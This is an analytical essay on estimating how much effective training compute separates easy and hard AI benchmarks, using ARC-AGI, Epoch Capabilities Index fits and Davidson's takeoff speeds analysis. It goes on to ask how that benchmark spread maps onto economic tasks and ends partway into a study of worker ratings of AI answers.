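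Intermediate scores show how many different factors contributed. At the end of its 2025 competition, ARC Prize listed a winning entry that scored 24 percent at $0.20 per puzzle. The best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 percent at $2.20. A system built around Gemini 3 Pro, which had the model refine its answers, reached 54 percent. Later, the company Poetiq reported 75 percent for a similar system built around GPT-5.2. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* notes that Poetiq had not trained the model specifically for the task. One observer objected that the method was specific to ARC puzzles and might not work elsewhere.

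If the score followed a logistic curve over time with a ceiling of 100 percent, these two endpoints would determine its slope. The log-odds went from −3.5 to 3.1 in 18 months, or 4.4 per year, so the rise from 10 to 90 percent took almost exactly one year. This is a duration, and it becomes a width only with an assumption about how fast effective compute was growing:

width in OOMs = years from 10 to 90 percent × growth in effective compute, in OOMs per year

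If training compute grew by 1 OOM per year, the curve would be 1 OOM wide, and faster growth would widen it in proportion. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate from 2022 that the compute of large training runs doubles about every nine months, or 0.4 OOMs per year. If only training compute had improved, the curve would therefore be 0.4 OOMs wide, a tenth of the width of even the narrower curves in the GPT-3 series. It is much more likely that other improvements caused most of the rise.

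Using a higher growth rate to include those improvements adds the assumption that they helped on ARC-AGI-2 as much as on the tasks used to estimate the rate. An average rate could come from a broad measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. But if developers worked especially hard on ARC-like puzzles, their effective compute on those puzzles grew faster than the average, and the calculated width would be too small. Estimating the growth rate from ARC-AGI-2 itself would be circular, because converting its rising scores into compute requires already knowing the slope, and therefore the width.

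A system that tries a puzzle many times may gain as much as it would from a larger training run, so reasoning time needs its own conversion rate into training compute, and that rate can differ from task to task. The same problems arise for any benchmark whose scores are known only by date, including the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on freelance projects. Measuring a benchmark's width in training compute would require testing models trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute, and giving them all the same time to reason.

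## How far apart the midpoints of different benchmarks lie

No single series of models covers both the easiest and the hardest benchmarks. Models still learning grade-school arithmetic score zero on research mathematics, and models that can do some research mathematics get almost everything right on the older tests. Measuring the distance between the midpoints of an easy and a hard benchmark therefore requires benchmarks of intermediate difficulty and models tested on several of them.

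Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, linked 38 benchmarks this way in late 2025. They gave each model a capability C, gave each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

This is the logistic curve again, with capability in place of compute, so one fit gives both the midpoint, D, and the width, 4.39/α.

The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models, each tested on at least four benchmarks. A least-squares fit estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, without using release dates or training compute. If some models were tested on benchmarks A and B, and others on B and C, the fit can place A relative to C even if no model was tested on both.

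Only the difference between C and D affects the score, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, the pronoun test, to 0 and its slope to 1.

They also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent, which fitted about as well as the S-curve. A line with the same slope as the S-curve at the midpoint has a width of 3.2/α, 27 percent less than the S-curve's 4.39/α. The midpoint doesn't move, so it depends less on the choice of formula than the width does.

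### Converting capability into compute

To estimate algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues needed to know how much capability extra compute buys. They assumed that for models trained with the same methods

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute in FLOP and b reflects the quality of the methods. One OOM of compute adds ln 10, or 2.303, to ln F, and therefore adds 2.303k to capability. They estimated k from three of Meta's model families, with four models in each.

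| Model family | k | Capability units per OOM | OOMs per capability unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.39 | 2.6 |

Because b stays fixed, these are OOMs of compute with unchanged methods, or OOMs of effective compute. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. Fitting k to all models at once gives 0.22, which is probably too high because models with more compute also tend to have better algorithms.

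The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a regularly updated version of the same fit. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports 264 models with a published score. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In the 2025 paper these two models had capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65, so one capability unit corresponds to 20/0.84, or 23.8 ECI points. As a check, OpenAI's o3 had a capability of 2.51, which converts to an ECI of 146.7, close to the 146.8 that Epoch AI later published.

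A tenfold increase in compute then corresponds to 9.2 ECI points (0.387 × 23.8), with a range of 6.6 to 11 across the three families.

The true uncertainty is probably larger, judging by Epoch's published ECI values. Meta trained all its Llama 2 models on the same amount of text, so the 70-billion-parameter model took ten times the compute of the 7-billion one. Their ECI values are 113.6 and 94.5, a gain of 19 points for one OOM. The gain from the smallest Llama 3.1 model to the largest is 12 points over 1.7 OOMs, or about 7 points per OOM. ECI values for weak models are hard to estimate, and Epoch's 90 percent interval for the smallest Llama 2 model runs from 68 to 103. A rate of 9.2 points per OOM is a reasonable central value, but anything from 7 to 19 is defensible.

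None of these Llama models has an ECI above 128, so applying the rate to harder benchmarks is an extrapolation. Reasoning time also matters more at higher ECIs. Epoch AI gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an ECI of 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with it. At 9.2 points per OOM, that 4.4-point difference corresponds to about half an OOM of training compute, though both scores come from the same training run.

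### Eight benchmarks from easy to hard

The table converts ECI points into orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training compute at the central rate. Slopes are per ECI point, and the underlying scores are corrected for chance on benchmarks where guessing would score above zero.

| Benchmark | Task | Midpoint (ECI) | Slope | Width in OOMs | Midpoint above GSM8K, in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 108 | 0.12 | 4.0 | 0 |
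| HellaSwag | Choose what happens next | 111 | 0.18 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| WinoGrande | Identify what a pronoun refers to | 112 | 0.078 | 6.1 | 0.4 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Competition mathematics | 137 | 0.26 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| ARC-AGI | Grid puzzles, first version | 145 | 0.21 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| WeirdML | Unusual machine-learning problems | 145 | 0.08 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | Advanced mathematics | 151 | 0.18 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
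| FrontierMath Tier 4 | The hardest FrontierMath problems | 162 | 0.20 | 2.4 | 5.8 |

The rows vary in quality. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the difficulty and slope of ARC-AGI and WeirdML directly. For GSM8K, OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, the figures come from approximate least-squares fits to scores and ECI values that Epoch published in 2025. The HellaSwag and WinoGrande rows use data from only two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For FrontierMath Tier 4, *A benchmark is a sensor* used Epoch's public code to estimate that a score of 50 percent corresponds to an ECI of 161.6 and 95 percent to an ECI of 176, which determines the slope.

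The midpoints span 54 ECI points, or 5.8 OOMs. The span would be 2.8 OOMs at the Llama 2 rate of 19 points per OOM, and 8.1 OOMs at the lowest rate, 6.6 points per OOM. The span is about twice the median benchmark width of 2.7 OOMs. That ratio does not depend on the conversion rate, which scales both numbers equally.

The widths of GSM8K and WinoGrande are close to the 3.6 and 5.9 OOMs from Apple's training series, but HellaSwag's is 2 OOMs narrower than in that series. The close matches could be luck, because the rate is so uncertain.

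ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same midpoint, an ECI of 145.4, but very different slopes. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 percent on ARC-AGI, and 35 on WeirdML. Scores on WeirdML reach 10 percent of their rise at an ECI of 118, which takes almost 2 orders of magnitude less training compute than on ARC-AGI, but reaching 90 percent takes almost 2 orders of magnitude more.

### Guessing and faulty answer keys

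The 2025 paper's curves all start at 0 percent, so they make no allowance for guessing. The paper defines a benchmark's difficulty as the capability at which a model scores 50 percent, but WinoGrande has two options per question, so random guessing also scores 50 percent on average. The zero of the paper's scale, which is set at WinoGrande's difficulty, therefore corresponds to a model that has learned nothing useful for the test.

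A score of 75 percent is halfway between guessing and a perfect score. With a slope of 1, the curve reaches 75 percent at a capability of ln 3, or 1.10. On the ECI scale, this moves WinoGrande's midpoint from 87 to 113, close to the 112 in the table. Without this correction, WinoGrande would be by far the easiest of the eight benchmarks, and their midpoints would span 8.1 OOMs instead of 5.8.

For its current index, Epoch rescales scores so that guessing earns 0. Where it knows that some of a benchmark's answers are wrong, it also rescales the highest achievable score to 1.

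The second correction matters most for FrontierMath. Epoch found errors in 43 percent of the problems in the original version of Tiers 1–3, so a perfect model could have scored only about 57 percent. Rescaling raises GPT-5's score, the highest in the 2025 data, from 27 to 47 percent. It also lowers the midpoint of a curve through the scores from about 156 to about 151, a drop of roughly half an OOM.

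### Midpoints that no model has reached

When every model scores low on a benchmark, estimating its midpoint means extrapolating from the flat start of a curve. Suppose two models with ECI values of 140 and 150 answer 2 and 10 questions out of 100 correctly. The logistic curve through those scores has its midpoint at 163. If the weaker model had answered 3 questions correctly, the curve would be shallower and the midpoint would be at 167. If it had answered only 1, the midpoint would be at 159. A difference of two correct answers therefore moves the midpoint by almost an order of magnitude of compute.

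*A benchmark is a sensor* quantifies this loss of precision near the top of the curve. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a score of 50 percent determines a model's ECI to within 0.75 points, but a score of 95 percent determines it only to within 4. The curve is as flat at 5 percent as at 95, so by the same calculation a very low score is just as uninformative. The calculation somewhat exaggerates the contrast because it assumes equal noise at every score, whereas actual scores tend to vary less near 0 and 100 percent.

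As Ho and colleagues suspected, the errors probably lean towards overestimating difficulty, and uncorrected faulty problems, like those in FrontierMath, are one reason.

Since November 2026, Epoch AI has reduced this problem by using a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each difficulty and slope. The model estimates how much slopes usually vary across the whole collection of benchmarks, which discourages extreme slopes on benchmarks with little data. This makes the estimate for the hard benchmark steadier, but also partly dependent on that benchmark resembling easier ones.

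Even strong models fail many of the tasks in *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026). The benchmark takes the published code of computer-science papers and deletes each paper's main contribution. To pass, an AI agent must write a replacement that beats the original code on every measure and every hidden test. Twelve agents each had one attempt at each of 48 tasks. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 58 percent, and 16 of the tasks were not solved by any agent.

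They then fitted agents and tasks to a shared scale adapted from Epoch's. A task's difficulty is its midpoint, the strength at which an agent would pass it half the time. The median task's difficulty was about equal to the strongest agent's strength, so roughly half the tasks have midpoints above the strength of any agent tested.

Pass/fail results alone would put no upper limit on the difficulty of the 16 tasks that no attempt passed. Mang and colleagues therefore also used partial results, namely which measures each attempt beat and how its final score compared with the original code's. On a task about speeding up video generation, for example, GPT-6 Astra was faster than the original on every clip but fell short on image quality in two of them. To keep the remaining estimates finite, Mang and colleagues made an assumption about how widely difficulties usually vary. They consider the estimates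 for individual tasks too uncertain to rank, but these additions make a typical difficulty meaningful.

Their scale also has no conversion into compute, so it shows that the tasks cover a wider range than the agents do, but not how many OOMs of compute that range represents.

### More benchmarks make a wider gap

The distance between the easiest and hardest benchmarks grows with the number of benchmarks, because each addition can extend the range but never shrink it. If the midpoints come from a normal distribution, the average distance between the lowest and highest is a known multiple of the standard deviation for any given number of benchmarks. The last column applies that multiple to the standard deviation of the eight midpoints above, which is about 21 ECI points, or 2.25 OOMs.

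| Number of benchmarks | Average gap in standard deviations | Gap in OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| 40 | 4.3 | 9.7 |
| 59 | 4.6 | 10.4 |

Comparing eight benchmarks could therefore give a gap of about 6 OOMs, while comparing all 59 in the current index could give about 10, even if the underlying distribution is the same. Any gap that extends to the last task, including Davidson's, also depends on how many tasks are compared.

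The gap also depends only on the two extreme benchmarks, and the hardest one usually has the least certain midpoint. If FrontierMath Tier 4's midpoint were 175 instead of 162, the gap would grow by a quarter, but the middle half of the midpoints would still span about 37 points, or 4 orders of magnitude.

A standard deviation or a pair of percentiles is a better measure of spread than the range because it does not grow systematically with the number of benchmarks. In a normal distribution, the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart. With only eight midpoints, the estimate is still imprecise. The 95 percent interval for the standard deviation runs from 1.5 to 4.6 OOMs, before allowing for uncertainty in the conversion rate. The midpoints also don't look much like a normal distribution, since three are clustered near 110 and the other five are at 137 or above.

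Benchmarks aren't a random sample of possible tests, because people design them to be hard for current models and Epoch prioritizes those that models have not yet saturated. Ho and colleagues found that difficulty rises with a benchmark's release date. They also estimated that the best models gained 0.55 capability units per year, or about 13 ECI points. At that pace, the 54 points between GSM8K and FrontierMath Tier 4 represent about four years of progress. A collection covering ten years of benchmarks would probably show a larger spread, even if the variety of tasks in any one year were the same.

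How people divide up tests matters too. FrontierMath appears four times in the index's list of 59, because it has two difficulty levels and Epoch lists an old and a new version of each. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves gives it nearly double the weight in the fit.

### Can one number describe a model?

All of these distances rest on the assumption that a single number can describe a model's capability, which holds fairly well on average. The fit by Ho and colleagues explained 81 percent of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71 percent on those with more than 25.

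The exceptions differ by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrated on coding and Google DeepMind on images. They also cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second dimension behind the scores, strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, which its author called "Claudiness".

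Specialisation can move a midpoint by more than an OOM. Qwen2.5-Coder is a family of models that Alibaba trained mainly for programming. Its smallest member has an ECI of 84.5 and scored 35 percent on GSM8K, where the curve predicts about 5 percent. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 84 percent, while Falcon-180B, with almost the same ECI, scored 54 percent. Within the Qwen2.5-Coder family, GSM8K's midpoint is at an ECI of about 94 instead of 108, a difference of 1.5 OOMs at the central rate. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models can get low index values despite being very capable in their own field.

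A benchmark's midpoint is therefore an average over the training methods of the models in the data. If developers put more effort into one kind of task, its midpoint falls relative to the others. Ho and colleagues looked for a general effect like this by comparing benchmarks whose results the major developers report with benchmarks whose results they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, or about 0.3 OOMs, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences as large.

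Epoch now also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that each index keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates the models' capabilities from scores in that field alone. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 is ahead in mathematics by about half an OOM at the central rate. However, Epoch scales every field's index to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The indexes can therefore show that one model is unusually good at mathematics, but not whether AI as a whole has advanced faster in mathematics than in software. This means they can't show whether the midpoints of the two fields' benchmarks are drifting apart.

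## The inference from benchmarks to economic tasks

Davidson explains the effective FLOP gap using a landscape, an image borrowed from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Each patch of land is a cognitive task. Its height is the effective compute needed to train AI that can perform the task, and its area is the task's share of all earnings in 2020. As effective compute grows, water rises and covers the lowest land first. The gap is how far the water must rise to go from covering 20 percent of the land to covering practically all of it.

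Nobody has measured how much training compute AI needs to perform each economic task, so Davidson used benchmarks as a sample. The inference works only if the differences in compute between a few language tests resemble the differences between the tasks people are paid to do.

### Davidson's calculation

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* starts from Finnveden's extrapolations of the GPT-3 results. With straight-line extrapolations, the first benchmark passes a score of 90 percent with about 4 orders of magnitude less training compute than the last, and with sigmoids the gap is about 5 orders of magnitude.

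He then leaves out text completion because it is nearly the same as the task GPT-3 was trained on, and this lowers the estimate to about 4 OOMs. Using the Chinchilla scaling law lowers it to about 3. Finally, he adds 2 OOMs because economic tasks vary more than benchmarks do, bringing the total to about 5.

The Chinchilla adjustment is about the right size. Finnveden's recalculation shortened the upper half of the average curve by about 30 percent, from 4.5 to 3.2 OOMs, and reducing 4 OOMs by 30 percent gives 2.8.

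Leaving out text completion is harder to justify. Davidson himself lists similarity to the training task as one reason AI will manage some work much earlier than other work. People are paid to draft routine text, which is close to what language models train on, so a text completion benchmark may represent part of the economy even if it is unusually easy.

Neither extrapolation includes ANLI, the benchmark on which GPT-3 did worst. GPT-3 had completed about a tenth of the rise on ANLI and about half on the average benchmark. If both curves are 4 to 5 OOMs wide, ANLI would take 2 to 2.5 OOMs more training compute than the average benchmark to reach 90 percent. Davidson notes the omission but makes no separate adjustment for it. The straight-line extrapolation also leaves out arithmetic and scrambled words, so the initial estimates of 4 and 5 OOMs cover different sets of tests.

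### From 5 OOMs to an overall guess of 4

Davidson combined the benchmark argument with several other kinds of evidence, giving each a weight from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Best guess in OOMs | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between domains, including benchmarks | 5 | 4 |
| Improvement within one domain | 5 | 3 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Animal brain size | 3 | 2 |
| Training on longer tasks | More than 5 | 2 |
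| Obstacles to partial automation | Smaller gap | 4 |

The five numerical guesses have a weighted average of 4.2 OOMs, counting "2 to 3" as 2.5 and "more than 5" as 5. This is close to Davidson's overall guess of 4, though he considers anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible. Changing the first row by 1 OOM moves the average by only 0.3. Without the 2 OOMs added for economic variety, the average would be 3.6.

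The first row also draws on a comparison between two AI systems with similar numbers of parameters. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, while the early language model GPT-1 took about 10¹⁹. Davidson infers that tasks requiring reinforcement learning might add another 4 OOMs, so he considers a gap of 8 OOMs plausible. But the two systems did not have similar economic value. GPT-1 could do very little paid work, so the comparison does not measure the compute gap between two automated tasks.

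The training requirements for AI that can do everything also limit the gap, even if benchmarks show a spread of 5 OOMs. Davidson's median estimate for those requirements was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and he doubted that 10²⁷ would be enough for 20 percent of tasks, so the gap could be at most 9 OOMs. His best guess for the gap would fall to 2 or 3 OOMs if full automation required only 10³⁰ FLOP, and rise to 5 or 6 if it required 10³⁸ or more. In a comment on Davidson's companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo preferred a requirement of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP and a gap of 2 OOMs.

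In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an unnamed reviewer objects to how Davidson combined the evidence. The reviewer argues that differences between domains deserve much more weight, because the gap is about those differences. The reviewer also considers the benchmark spread and the brain comparisons to be lower bounds. Averaging lower bounds makes little sense, because if one piece of evidence implies a gap of at least 5 orders of magnitude and another implies at least 2, the gap is at least 5.

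Davidson accepts part of this. He calls the evidence from brains and from single domains "low-end". In the companion post, he says the brain comparisons ignore AI's uneven strengths and that the benchmark spread probably understates the gap. He still counts all of this evidence towards the overall guess.

The reviewer's logic is right for exact bounds, but these are rough guesses, and the largest of several rough guesses tends to be too high. If five bounds had the same true value and each had a typical error of 2 OOMs, the largest would exceed the true value by 2.3 OOMs on average. Giving more weight to the evidence between domains avoids this problem and still answers most of the objection.

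The reviewer also doubts that the gap stays the same size as algorithms improve. In one set of experiments, loss scaled with compute to the power −0.167 for an older type of network and −0.197 for transformers, the type behind current language models. A gap of 5 OOMs on the older network would be 4.2 OOMs on transformers. Davidson likewise expects that better scaling laws may shrink the benchmark spread further.

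In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander says the estimate rests on "a lot of hand-wavy considerations". Davidson himself ranks the gap second only to the training requirements among inputs that are both very important and very uncertain.

### Evidence from within one domain

Davidson also considered how quickly performance improves within a domain. Besides comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3, he looked at scaling papers and found that increasing compute by two orders of magnitude raised scores on broad benchmarks such as BIG-Bench and MMLU by roughly 10 to 40 percent.

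If these are percentage points, the gain is 5 to 20 points per OOM. A logistic curve from 0 to 100 percent climbs by b/4 per OOM at its midpoint. If s is the gain per OOM as a fraction of the full rise, then b = 4s, and

width = 4.39 / (4s) = 1.10 / s

A gain of 20 points per OOM therefore implies a width of 5.5 OOMs, and a gain of 5 points implies 22.

This calculation is weak because it assumes the models were at the midpoint. The curve is flatter everywhere else, so the same gain away from the midpoint implies a steeper curve overall and a smaller width. If the 10-point gain over 2 OOMs took a score from 5 to 15 percent instead of from 45 to 55, the log-odds would rise by 1.21, making b about 0.6 and the width 7.3 OOMs rather than 22.

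Correcting for chance also narrows the curve. On a four-option test like MMLU, a gain of 10 raw points is 13% of the possible rise from 25% to 100%, which reduces the 22 OOMs to about 16. But if Davidson meant relative increases rather than percentage points, the gains would usually be smaller and the curves wider. The 22 OOM figure is therefore very weak evidence for such a wide curve.

BIG-Bench and MMLU also cover several domains, and much of the width of their curves comes from scores on different tasks rising at different levels of compute. That makes a broad benchmark more relevant to the gap than Davidson's label suggests. If its items were a representative sample of economic tasks, weighted by pay, its curve would show the share of the economy that AI could automate at each level of compute. The gap would then be the increase in compute needed to go from 20 percent to nearly 100 percent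 on that curve.

Go is a better example of a single domain. An intermediate amateur and the best player are about 2,800 Elo points apart, and each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points to AlphaGo's rating. Davidson calculates that closing that gap took 4 to 9 doublings, or about 1 to 3 OOMs. Closing the gap from just below professional level took only 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* makes a similar estimate for whole professions. It estimates that one order of magnitude of effective compute adds roughly 1.2 standard deviations of human ability, with very large error bars, while also allowing for more and faster copies of the AI. At that rate, moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of a profession would take about two orders of magnitude. The estimate is based partly on exam results, in which GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5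 standard deviations on the SAT and 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE.

The reviewer argues that this is fundamentally the wrong kind of evidence for estimating the gap. AI has surpassed the best humans at Go without being able to do most other work, so the compute needed to cross the human range in Go is little help in estimating how much more nursing would require. The objection is convincing for Go and for individual professions, but weaker for broad benchmarks, because their curves already include differences between tasks.

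### Selection for difficulty

Designers aim for tests that are hard but not impossible for current models, so benchmarks from the same period tend to have midpoints closer together than a random sample of tasks would. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* partly attributes the similar trends across GPT-3's test categories to this selection. Many designers had also removed questions that an earlier language model could answer.

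Davidson tentatively adds 2 OOMs to allow for this selection and for the greater variety of economic tasks, many of which involve more than language. As a simple model, suppose the difficulty of economic tasks follows a normal distribution, and designers draw ten benchmarks only from the middle 80 percent. The distance from the easiest to the hardest would then be about 60 percent of what ten unrestricted draws would give, so correcting a distance of 3 OOMs would give about 5, which matches Davidson's figure. If the benchmarks came only from the middle half, the corrected figure would be about 8.5.

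An allowance of 2 OOMs is therefore reasonable if the benchmarks cover most of the range of real tasks, but much too small if they cover only a narrow part of it. Finnveden's description of what the tests measure suggests that the part is fairly narrow. He expected a model with near-perfect scores to be easy to adapt to customer service, scheduling and routine research assistance, but he thought the scores gave little direct evidence about long-term planning, understanding particular people or producing new scientific ideas.

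### Weighting by economic value

Benchmarks are not weighted by economic value, so a minor word puzzle counts as much as a reading test in the training compute gap between the first benchmark and the last.

In a hypothetical example, AI can perform four tasks once training compute reaches 10²⁶, 10²⁸, 10³⁰ and 10³¹ FLOP, respectively. If the tasks count equally, the first is 25 percent of the total, so AI passes the 20 percent mark at 10²⁶ FLOP and the gap is 5 OOMs. If the tasks count in proportion to their wages, and the first accounts for 5 percent and the second for 45 percent, AI doesn't pass the mark until 10²⁸ FLOP and the gap shrinks to 3 OOMs.

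The weights affect only where the gap starts, because it ends when AI can do "all tasks", including the hardest one, however little it pays. If a task worth 0.1 percent of wages required 10³⁶ FLOP, it would add 5 orders of magnitude to the gap. Davidson's definition uses "~100 percent", which allows one to ignore such a task, but the estimate then depends on what share of the hardest tasks one ignores.

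He also counts the thinking within physical jobs as cognitive tasks. A plumber, for example, interprets how a fault looks and sounds and decides what to do from second to second. The wage total includes this work, but the GPT-3 tests do not.

### Reliability

Davidson compares benchmarks at a score of 90 percent, but some employers may need 99 percent or more. On a curve 4 OOMs wide, going from 90 to 99 percent takes another 2.2 OOMs of training compute.

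If all tasks have the same slope, a stricter standard delays every task equally and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. If the slopes differ, the gap between an easy task A and a hard task C is the difference in midpoints plus a multiple of 1/b_C − 1/b_A, and that multiple rises from 2.20 at 90 percent to 4.60 at 99. Suppose the midpoints are 2 OOMs apart, and the curves are 2 OOMs wide for A and 6 for C. The gap is then 4 OOMs at 90 percent and 6.2 at 99. If the easy task had the wider curve instead, a stricter standard would shrink the gap or even reverse the order.

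Tasks also differ in how much reliability they require. Davidson's example is driving, which requires far more than drafting an email. Suppose AI performance on both tasks follows the same curve, 4 OOMs wide, but an email assistant is useful at 90 percent and an AI driver only at 99.9 percent. The driver would then need 4.3 OOMs more compute, although this estimate relies on the far end of a fitted curve, where benchmarks provide almost no data. Comparing benchmarks at a single score leaves out this source of spread.

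Two considerations make the requirement less severe. Finnveden's tests contain many questions chosen because a model had failed them, so a system that gets 90 percent of those right may do better on everyday requests. Employers can also check the output. If a reviewer catches nine out of ten mistakes, a 10 percent error rate falls to about 1 percent. This works best where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, which Davidson also lists as a feature of tasks that suit AI.

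A commenter on the companion post argued that trust could become the main obstacle to automating AI research, because people would spend more and more of their remaining work checking output they don't yet trust. Davidson agreed that this was plausible, but replied that his forecast concerns AI that could readily automate the work, whether or not anyone lets it. AI that lacked only people's trust could therefore still count. On this definition, the gap excludes some demands for reliability, but not those that make the AI unprofitable to use.

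### From first-to-last to 20-to-100 percent

The benchmark figure covers the distance from the first test to the last, whereas the gap starts when AI can do 20 percent of tasks. The reviewer also overlooks this difference in describing the gap as running from the easiest economically useful task to the hardest. In Davidson's simulation, built around his estimate, a gap of 4 OOMs from 20 to 100 percent of tasks corresponds to 6 OOMs from the first task to the last.

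However, a small sample is unlikely to include the easiest and hardest tasks, which partly cancels the error. Finnveden fitted sigmoids to ten categories. If difficulty is normally distributed, the easiest and hardest of ten benchmarks are on average 3.1 standard deviations apart. That is close to the 3.2 standard deviations between the 20th percentile, which is 0.84 below the mean, and the 99th, which is 2.33 above it. The calculation needs a cutoff below 100 percent because a normal distribution has no hardest task. Moving the cutoff from 99 to 99.9 percent would increase the distance to 3.9 standard deviations.

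The match is less close with other distributions. The table shows the implied gap, in OOMs, for four distributions, assuming that ten benchmarks span 5 OOMs.

| Distribution of task difficulty | 20 to 99 percent | 20 to 99.9 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Heavier tails on both sides (Laplace) | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Long tail of hard tasks (exponential) | 7.7 | 11.8 |
| Long tail of easy tasks (reversed exponential) | 2.8 | 2.8 |

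A symmetrical heavy tail matters little up to 99 percent, but a long tail on one side matters a lot because the gap includes all the hardest tasks and leaves out the easiest fifth.

Davidson's companion post offers a historical reason to expect a long tail of hard tasks. Most people in 1700 worked in agriculture, and machines may since have taken over more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks people did then, using methods that could not come close to automating the rest. Many other tasks, such as arithmetic and looking up records, are unusually easy for computers, but machines already did much of that work by 2020. Those tasks therefore have little weight in a gap based on 2020 wages, which makes the last row of the table less likely than the third.

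Chance also affects the range, which typically varies by about a quarter between sets of ten randomly chosen benchmarks, even with a normal distribution. Finnveden's ten curves represent categories, several of which combine more than one test. Averaging pulls extreme tests towards the middle, so individual benchmarks would probably have a wider range.

### Why real tasks could be closer together

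Davidson also gives a reason the gap could be small even if individual skills are far apart. Giving a presentation, for example, involves learning about the topic, planning, writing, checking for mistakes and speaking. AI that can write a presentation only from a specially formatted plan may save no time, because someone has to prepare that plan. Employers may therefore gain little until AI can do nearly all the steps.

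He illustrates this with a model of 100 basic tasks. Each larger task requires 90 of them, and AI becomes useful for a larger task only once it can do 80 of those 90. If AI masters the basic tasks in random order, almost all the larger tasks become partly automatable late in the process and fully automatable soon afterwards.

This effect can narrow the gap considerably. If the difficulty of the basic tasks follows a normal distribution, AI becomes useful at around the 89th percentile. That is 1.1 standard deviations below the 99th percentile, about a third of the distance between the 20th and the 99th. A gap of 5 OOMs for basic tasks would therefore shrink to less than 2 OOMs for larger ones.

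That result depends on the threshold of 80 out of 90. If AI became useful after 45 of the 90 steps, the distance would be 2.3 standard deviations, or nearly three-quarters of the original gap. Companies can also redesign work so that people do only the steps AI cannot. Davidson's definition allows them just one year for such changes, which favours a small gap. He concedes that companies would have more time to adapt if the transition took decades, though in his model even a large gap took less than 20 years to cross.

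The reviewer would prefer to model such delays separately rather than treat them as a smaller gap. Both shorten the period between partial and full automation, but they affect progress toward full automation differently. With a delay, capable AI exists before companies can use it, whereas a smaller gap means that capable AI arrives later.

Benchmark selection could also exaggerate the spread. Finnveden warned that if designers keep filtering for questions that models fail, the hardest tests may end up measuring narrow weaknesses that rarely matter in practice. ANLI, with its adversarial questions, already did this to some extent. Developers have good reason to train models on valuable work that the models still do badly, which would help them do the most lucrative hard tasks sooner. Developers have less reason to train models on an obscure puzzle, unless it becomes a popular benchmark.

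## Measurements on work tasks themselves

Davidson relied on benchmarks in 2023 because nobody had measured how much training compute AI needs for each economic task. Researchers have since tested AI directly on thousands of work tasks. Estimating the effective FLOP gap without benchmarks, however, would require both a representative sample of tasks and models with known training compute. The largest study of work tasks has a broad sample but no compute data, and the experiments that track compute cover only four professions. Researchers therefore still need benchmarks to estimate the gap, but they can now use direct measurements to test some of the assumptions behind that approach.

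### 60,000 ratings by workers

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech tested 41 language models on tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of what people in each occupation do. They kept the 62.6 percent of the list's 18,786 tasks that GPT-4 judged a language model could speed up by at least 10 percent. GPT-5 then wrote examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed for an answer. The examples range from splitting a restaurant bill three ways, about five minutes' work, to designing a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturing firm, about a week's work.

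People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated five models' answers to each example, without knowing that AI had written them. They used a scale of 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. The results cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings. Workers rated 60 percent of answers as acceptable, 49.7 percent as at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 percent as better than an average worker's.

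Mertens and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to these ratings, with task length in place of compute:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀ T

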